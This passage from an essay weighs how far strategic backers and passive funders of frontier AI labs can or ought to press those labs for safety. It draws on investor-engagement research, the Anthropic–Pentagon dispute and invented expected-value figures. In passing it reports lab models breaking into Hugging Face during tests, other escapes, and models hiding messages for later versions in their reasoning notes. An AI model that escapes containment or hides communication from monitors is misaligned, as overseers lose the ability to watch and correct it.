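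The finding on consultation and control matters most here because a backer without votes may still have contractual rights over some decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these rights cover safety or whether they survived the later rewriting of the contracts. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. She was concerned that the backers have too much influence, but someone who wants them to restrain the labs may worry that they have too little.

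### Channels of influence compared

The table lists each investor's main channels. The Microsoft column covers OpenAI, and the Amazon, Google and ordinary shareholder columns cover Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in both. "Unclear" marks a point that the published accounts leave open.

| Channel | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Nvidia | Ordinary shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Unclear, but it cannot choose directors | None on general matters | None on general matters | Unclear at OpenAI; probably none at Anthropic | One per share, against a founders' majority |
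| Board seats | None; gave up its observer's seat in 2024 | None by vote; observer rights unclear | None by vote; observer rights unclear | Unclear | None |
| Consent rights | Unclear | Changes that harm Class N, if Google agrees; otherwise unclear | Changes that harm Class N, if Amazon agrees; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Changes that harm Class A, with many others |
| Information | Licence to OpenAI's models | Prices and commercial terms; safety tests unclear | Prices and commercial terms; safety tests unclear | Unclear | Public filings |
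| Computing | Large supplier; right to stop unclear | Large supplier; right to stop unclear | Large supplier and chip designer; right to stop unclear | Sells scarce chips; terms unclear | None |
| Distribution | First to sell, no longer the only seller | Can probably decline to resell | Can probably decline to resell | None known | None |
| Future funding | Unclear | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | About $10 billion, with targets | Unclear | Can refuse to buy new shares |
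| Public pressure | Strong | Strong | Strong, but a rival's motives look suspect | Considerable | Weak alone |

The ordinary shareholder has more votes at Anthropic than Amazon does, but Amazon has every other advantage. A test of responsibility based only on control rights would therefore assign more responsibility to the shareholder than to a company with $161 billion of stock, which is absurd. Yet Amazon's practical power is also uncertain, because it depends on rights that may not exist and on threats that would hurt Amazon too. Its strongest undisputed means of influence is public pressure. If Amazon announced that it would not sell a Claude model because it thought the model unsafe, customers and regulators would pay attention whatever the contract allowed.

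Several backers also have stakes in more than one lab. RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's funding round in February included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon's money had bought it about 5% of OpenAI by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. In late 2025, Microsoft promised Anthropic $5 billion and Nvidia promised it $10 billion, and both joined Anthropic's private placement a year later.

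A company that sells several labs' models could limit the replacement effect. If Amazon asks Anthropic alone to wait for outside tests, customers may turn to OpenAI. But Amazon can now sell OpenAI's models as well, so it could ask the same of both labs, and neither would lose customers to the other on Amazon's marketplace. Microsoft could do the same. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so in theory it could ask this of more labs, though it would lose more sales than anyone if the labs slowed down.

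An investor in two rival labs may also gain less from a race between them, since one lab's success comes partly at the other's expense. Economists who study common ownership, in which the same investors own competing firms, suspect that it makes the firms compete less. They usually regard this as a harm because customers pay higher prices, but someone worried about a reckless race between AI labs might see it as a benefit. Amazon and Microsoft might still break competition law if they agreed on a joint condition for selling new models.

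## Evidence on whether investor influence changes what companies do

Strategic backers have few formal powers over the labs, but companies sometimes do what an investor asks even when the investor cannot force them. Economists have studied how often this happens at ordinary listed companies, mostly by looking at requests about pollution, social issues and how the board is run. Frontier labs differ from those companies in important ways, and the investors known to have pressed a lab for something have rarely asked for more caution.

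### Private requests

An investor who wants a company to change usually starts by writing to its managers or meeting them, which finance researchers call *engagement*. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analyses a private database of such requests from one large institutional investor with a strong commitment to responsible investment. Karakaş (2015), summarising the paper for a Harvard law forum, counts 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, each of which could include several letters or meetings.

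The companies made the change the investor wanted in 18% of these attempts. Requests about corporate governance, such as how a board works, succeeded 24% of the time, and requests about environmental or social matters succeeded 13% of the time. The environmental and social requests also took more effort, with an average of 3.7 contacts per attempt against 2.2 for governance requests. Successful attempts lasted almost a year and a half on average, though half succeeded within a year.

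Companies that worried about their reputation and had the means to change were more likely to agree to investors' requests, especially environmental and social ones. Investors were also more likely to succeed if they had already won a concession from the same company, or if they worked with other investors and interested groups.

These rates probably overstate the investor's influence, because some companies would have made the changes anyway. If an investor asks a company to publish a pollution target that it already planned to publish a month later, the investor will record a success. The data also come from a single investor, which chose which companies to approach and may have been unusually good at persuading them.

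Most of the successful requests seem to have been good for business. Over the following year, shares of companies that agreed rose 7.1% more than shares of companies of similar size, while failed attempts had no detectable effect. For climate requests, the extra gain was 10.3%. Investors may have made the companies more valuable, or managers may have agreed mainly to changes that would pay for themselves. Either way, the 13% success rate better predicts whether a lab would agree to isolate its test environments properly, which also protects the lab, than whether it would agree to postpone its best product for six months.

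### Index managers and carbon emissions

Index fund companies are an important test because their savers, like the bus driver, are passive funders. *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) studies the three largest, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. These firms rarely choose which companies to own, but they hold so much stock that their votes may decide a close contest. They also talk to managers often, and BlackRock alone met directors or executives of 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019.

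In the working paper that preceded the article, Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020) compared the Big Three's holdings with companies' carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2018. Companies in which the Big Three's stake was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between companies) later emitted about 2% less. The link appeared mainly where the Big Three had large stakes, and it grew stronger as they made public environmental commitments.

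The Big Three might own more of the companies that were already becoming cleaner, in which case their ownership didn't cause the cuts. To address this, the researchers used the boundary between two stock indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the thousand largest American companies and the Russell 2000 the next two thousand, so a small difference in size can move a company near the boundary from one to the other. Joining the Russell 2000 tends to increase the Big Three's stake, because a company near the boundary is among the largest in that index. Companies that joined it this way cut their emissions afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that ownership had an effect, though only for medium-sized companies.

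Nobody observed a request from BlackRock causing a particular cut in emissions. The Big Three also gave relatively little support to shareholder proposals on climate, so any effect they had probably came from private conversations and managers' fear of how they would vote. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a dirty power station to a buyer who keeps it running.

Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that the Big Three may press for lower emissions partly out of self-interest, since their funds own shares across nearly the whole market and lose money when one company damages the others. The Big Three may also want to attract savers who care about the climate.

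### Voting and selling

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) used a mathematical model to ask whether a shareholder with a conscience should vote for better conduct ("voice") or sell the shares ("exit"). In their model, a dirty company does damage worth *h* and could prevent it by spending *d*, so cleaning up is worthwhile for society if *h* is greater than *d*. Responsible shareholders give other people's welfare a weight *λ*, which is 0 for a completely selfish person and 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as about herself.

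A shareholder who owns a fraction *x* of a company loses about *xd* if it spends *d* on a clean-up that prevents harm *h*. She votes for the clean-up if *λ*(*h* − *d*) is greater than *xd*, where *λ* is the weight she gives strangers' interests relative to her own. Suppose a lab could spend $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage, a net gain to the world of $9 billion. Someone with a millionth of the shares would lose $1,000, so she would vote for the spending if *λ* were more than about one nine-millionth. Someone with 14.6%, Amazon's share of Anthropic, would lose $146 million, so *λ* would have to be more than about 1.6%.

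Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly responsible. Selling does much less, because selfish investors buy the shares that responsible ones give up. Unless the most responsible investors are willing to bear most of the cost of a company's clean-up themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can even do harm by pushing a company into a clean-up that costs more than the damage it prevents. If most investors are purely selfish, though, voting achieves nothing, and selling works better but still has little effect.

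A review of earlier research found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can affect the cost of capital for other kinds of asset. A shareholder who sells Anthropic stock on the Nasdaq therefore probably has no effect on Anthropic. A fund that refuses to join a private funding round at OpenAI is more likely to be noticed, at least if few others can invest as much.

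The result about voting depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that shareholders vote directly on whether the company should be clean and the company must obey. The second is that everyone knows how large the damage would be.

### What carries over to a founder-controlled lab

Neither assumption is true of Anthropic. The founders have a majority of the votes on general matters, so the other shareholders' moral views don't affect the result. Amodei, with about 2% of the company, would lose about $20 million in the example, and would need to give strangers a weight of only 0.2% to approve the spending. If he refused, it would more likely be because he thought the danger was smaller than $10 billion, or expected a careless rival to take Anthropic's customers, than because he was too selfish. An investor would then have to persuade him about the facts, which votes do little to help with.

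The emissions results also apply poorly to Anthropic. The Big Three seem to affect emissions where their votes might be decisive, and no index manager's vote can be decisive at Anthropic. Their influence over Anthropic's backers may matter more. The bus driver's fund probably also owns Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose shareholders can in principle outvote management, and it could press those companies to use their leverage over the labs.

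Shareholders have begun to ask Amazon about the financial side of AI. SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union pension funds, has proposed that Amazon report what it earns from its data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI labs. The proposal notes that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was −$42 billion over the year to September. It contains no request for Amazon to seek safety tests at Anthropic, although *Artificial Intelligence*, SOC Investment Group's overview of its work on the subject, mentions that the labs themselves see "perhaps existential" risks. The group has filed similar proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. If the proposals passed, Amazon might spend more slowly on computing power, which would also slow the labs, or it might equally want Anthropic to earn more sooner.

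Investors may now have less influence through this channel. In 2021, 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority, up from 3% in 2016, according to Broccardo and colleagues. Large fund managers have since given many such proposals less support. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* reports that the US stock market regulator proposed in September 2026 to stop overseeing the shareholder proposal process. Microsoft has agreed to keep its existing rules for one more year. The emissions data end in 2018, when fund managers were making more climate promises each year, so the data may reflect a more favourable period than the present.

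The research on private requests applies best to Anthropic, because a request needs no votes. Anthropic cares a good deal about its reputation for caution, has plenty of cash for changes, and deals with its largest backers daily. But it is growing quickly, whereas investors in the study mostly approached large, mature companies that were doing poorly. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months and the average successful request took longer than that.

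### Anthropic's investors and the Department of War

Investors have influenced a frontier lab without using votes at least once. In November 2023, according to TIME, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for Sam Altman's return. They used their influence to reverse the board's decision to remove him, not to restrain the company.

In 2026 Anthropic's investors faced a dispute between the lab and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which he said would stop government contractors from using Claude in any part of their business. President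 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Most of the investors kept quiet in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. One investor said speaking out might make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the label, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

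Anthropic's investors were more active in private. Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026) reports that Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy, the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the administration. They wanted to prevent a ban that would have hurt Anthropic's sales to businesses, which made up about 80% of its revenue. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person familiar with the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

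There is no sign that the investors changed Anthropic's position, and Amodei kept the two bans. The label evidently followed, since *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company asking the court in October to revisit a 2–1 ruling about it. But this is weak evidence that investors are powerless, because they may never have asked Amodei to drop the bans. Some of them told Reuters that he would alienate employees and customers who admired his stand if he were seen to give in. For a few days that stand made Claude the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. Staff and customers probably mattered more to Amodei here than shareholders did.

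The dispute is also one of the few cases in which a replacement effect can be observed. On the Friday Trump gave his order, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, and the State Department switched to OpenAI too. Anthropic lost the contract by refusing, but its refusal did not keep AI out of military use. However, Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the agreement holds, OpenAI replaced Anthropic's sales without allowing the uses Anthropic objected to, and Anthropic's refusal may even have helped OpenAI get the same terms. An investor considering the replacement effect should ask whether anyone else would do the harmful thing, since a rival may take the business without doing it.

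### Who asked for restraint after OpenAI's incidents

The requests for restraint in 2026 came mostly from people who work at the labs. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to continue as fast as possible so the models would be released on time, according to a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI research done by AI. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

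OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* treats the pause as the company's own decision, and its headline contrasts the pause with Meta's acceleration. In September Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* quotes his reasoning that a private company can make decisions that do not necessarily serve its shareholders. He presented investors as people he needed protection from, although it also suits a chief executive to argue that nobody else should have a say.

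No account of these months describes a backer asking OpenAI to delay a model, refusing to sell one, or making new money depend on safer tests. OpenAI was raising money again by the autumn, at a much higher valuation than in the spring. Backers may have made such requests privately, which the quiet talks about the Pentagon suggest they prefer. They may also not have known enough to object. Outside researchers told NPR, in the report that WYSO carried, that OpenAI had known about other escapes and kept quiet. A backer that learned of the faults only when the public did could hardly have objected in the spring, as the two employees did.

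### What the backers said

Of the several backers that commented publicly, Microsoft was among the warmest towards Amodei's call for a slower pace. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", meaning enough time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and welcomed outside evaluators inside the labs. According to NDTV, he was not calling for a halt. He also said AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and wants businesses to be able to avoid depending on a few model suppliers. Both aims are reasonable, but they would also help Microsoft, which sells many companies' models and is developing its own.

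In October Nadella went further and asked for an "emergency brake", a way for an authorised person to stop a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). It was one of seven principles for businesses that use AI, which he thinks should treat every advanced model like an employee who might go wrong. A hospital that followed his advice could switch off a faulty model in its own building. The advice does not cover what OpenAI may train or release, or what Microsoft would do if OpenAI trained something reckless.

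Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, talked more directly about OpenAI. According to Financial Express, OpenAI had found that its models were leaving messages for later versions of themselves by altering the working notes they write while reasoning. Suleyman told CNBC that this was "a pretty serious situation", praised the debate about slowing down and defended regulation. He did not say that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to change anything.

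He was more critical of Anthropic, in which Microsoft also has a stake. He objected to a document used in training Claude that treats questions about its consciousness and welfare as open, because he thinks a model that believes it has rights would be harder to switch off. This may be the clearest public example of a senior executive at an investor criticising a specific safety practice at a lab. He also runs a division that competes with Anthropic, so the company could easily discount his criticism.

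The table compares what the four largest strategic backers said about a slower pace with what they did about the White House accord, which companies could sign in late September. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* describes a one-page accord with promises of internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to read the audits, but no penalties or deadline.

| Backer | Labs it has invested in | On a slower pace | White House accord |
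|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | In favour of "deliberate pacing", not a halt | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Release models only when safe; no support for an industry-wide slowdown | Attended, did not sign |
| Google | Anthropic | Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said Amodei's essay pointed to "the right path" | Parent company signed |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic | Against a coordinated slowdown | Signed |

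Nvidia signed while opposing a slowdown, and Microsoft favoured one but did not sign, so speeches and signatures don't reliably show what a backer would do in private. All of these positions also concern the whole industry or the backer's own products, whereas a duty to restrain a lab would require Microsoft to say something to OpenAI. Microsoft may have done so, but its public statements are not evidence that it did.

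### An invented calculation

We can use this evidence to estimate roughly how much a backer's request might reduce the danger by multiplying four numbers: the probability that the lab causes a catastrophe, the chance that the backer persuades it to change, the share of the risk that the change removes, and the share of that reduction that remains after rival labs respond. The last number is one minus the replacement effect.

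All the figures here are invented. Suppose the lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A strategic backer has a 10% chance of persuading it to adopt a safeguard that would remove 20% of the risk, and rivals then bring back half of what the safeguard removed. The expected reduction is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a passive funder makes the same request with a 0.01% chance of success. The reduction is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times smaller.

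| Replacement effect | Strategic backer | Passive funder |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 99% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

A larger replacement effect shrinks both results, but the strategic backer's is still a thousand times the passive funder's in every row except the last. The replacement effect depends on the lab, its rivals and the request, not on who makes the request, so it cancels out when we compare two investors who ask for the same thing. Rivals that would carry on can make both investors' duties small, but Google still owes more than an index-fund saver unless replacement is complete, which makes both duties zero.

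The invented figures are not unreasonable. A 10% chance of success is a little below the 13% that environmental and social requests achieved, though those requests were often profitable and this one may not be. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives 2%, which matches the average emissions cut at companies where the Big Three owned more. The match is a coincidence, since that figure measures the effect of larger stakes on emissions, not of requests on catastrophic risk, but it suggests that investors' influence, where it exists, may reduce a problem by a few per cent. The 1% is much more open to dispute. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His figure covers all labs together, and many researchers would put it far lower. Changing the 1% to 10% would make both investors' results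 ten times larger.

Requests that would remove more risk also tend to be less likely to succeed. A lab will probably agree more readily to an extra week of testing than to a year's pause, but the week will remove less of the risk. A 50% chance of removing 4% of the risk and a 10% chance of removing 20% both remove 2% on average, and the smaller request probably strains the partnership less. A backer that wanted to do its duty with little strain on the partnership would start with modest requests and could ask again, since earlier successes at a company make later ones more likely.

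### When replacement removes the duty

The replacement effect of a delay depends on how far ahead the lab is and how long it waits. If a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and postpones a model by two months, nobody else can release an equally powerful model in that time, so the whole delay counts and the replacement effect is zero. If the lab waits for a year, the rival catches up after four months, so the world gains only four of the twelve months and the replacement effect is two-thirds. A lab that is level with its rivals gains the world no time by waiting alone. In general, if the lead is *g* months and the delay is *t* months, the replacement effect is 1 − *g*/*t* when the delay is longer than the lead, and zero otherwise.

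This assumes that only the time before such a model exists matters and that rivals do not speed up in response. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the formula shows why a few weeks' pause by the leading lab can be worth asking for even when a long pause is not. Safeguards against a lab's own accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are even better because their replacement effect is close to zero.

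The earlier rule, which compares the expected harm prevented with the burden, gives a threshold for when a partly replaced reduction is still worth a sacrifice. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and the strategic backer's request would, before any replacement, prevent an expected $2 billion of it. If making the request costs the backer $200 million in lost fees, it is worthwhile as long as the replacement effect is below 90%. If the request instead cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth and cost Amazon $39 billion on paper, it would not be worthwhile even with no replacement, unless the catastrophe were about twenty times worse. Anyone who counts human extinction will think that condition is easily met.

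Under the same rule, whether the passive funder should write a letter depends on her chance of changing a lab's mind. If that chance is 0.01%, her request has an expected value of $2 million before replacement. If the letter takes $50 worth of her time, then unless replacement is almost total, she too has a duty to write it, and a less burdensome one. But a single saver's chance is surely lower than that. If it is one in a billion, the letter is worth $20 before replacement, and she has no duty to write it. The 0.01% figure fits a large pension scheme better than one of its members, which is a reason to expect more from the people who manage her savings than from her.

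Complete replacement removes the duty to ask for that particular change, because the request would prevent nothing. If the rival is more careless than the lab that holds back, the replacement effect is above 100% and the request does harm. With the invented figures and a replacement effect of 150%, a successful request by the strategic backer would raise the expected risk by 1 in 10,000, so the backer would have a duty not to ask for a delay. Labs have a motive to claim that their rivals are more careless, so a backer should want evidence about the rival's safeguards before accepting the claim. It may be able to get that evidence if it has also invested in the rival.

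Replacement does not remove the duties that come from having paid for a dangerous model. A backer can also try to reduce the replacement effect itself. Suppose Amazon asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to adopt the safeguard before it sold their next models, and this cut the replacement effect from 50% to 20%. Its request to Anthropic would then reduce the risk by 1 in 6,250 instead of 1 in 10,000, before counting any improvement at OpenAI. The saver cannot do this, so her effect would stay at 1 in 10 million, and Amazon's would be 1,600 times as large. Replacement therefore cancels out except for investors with ties to several labs, because they can change how rivals respond.
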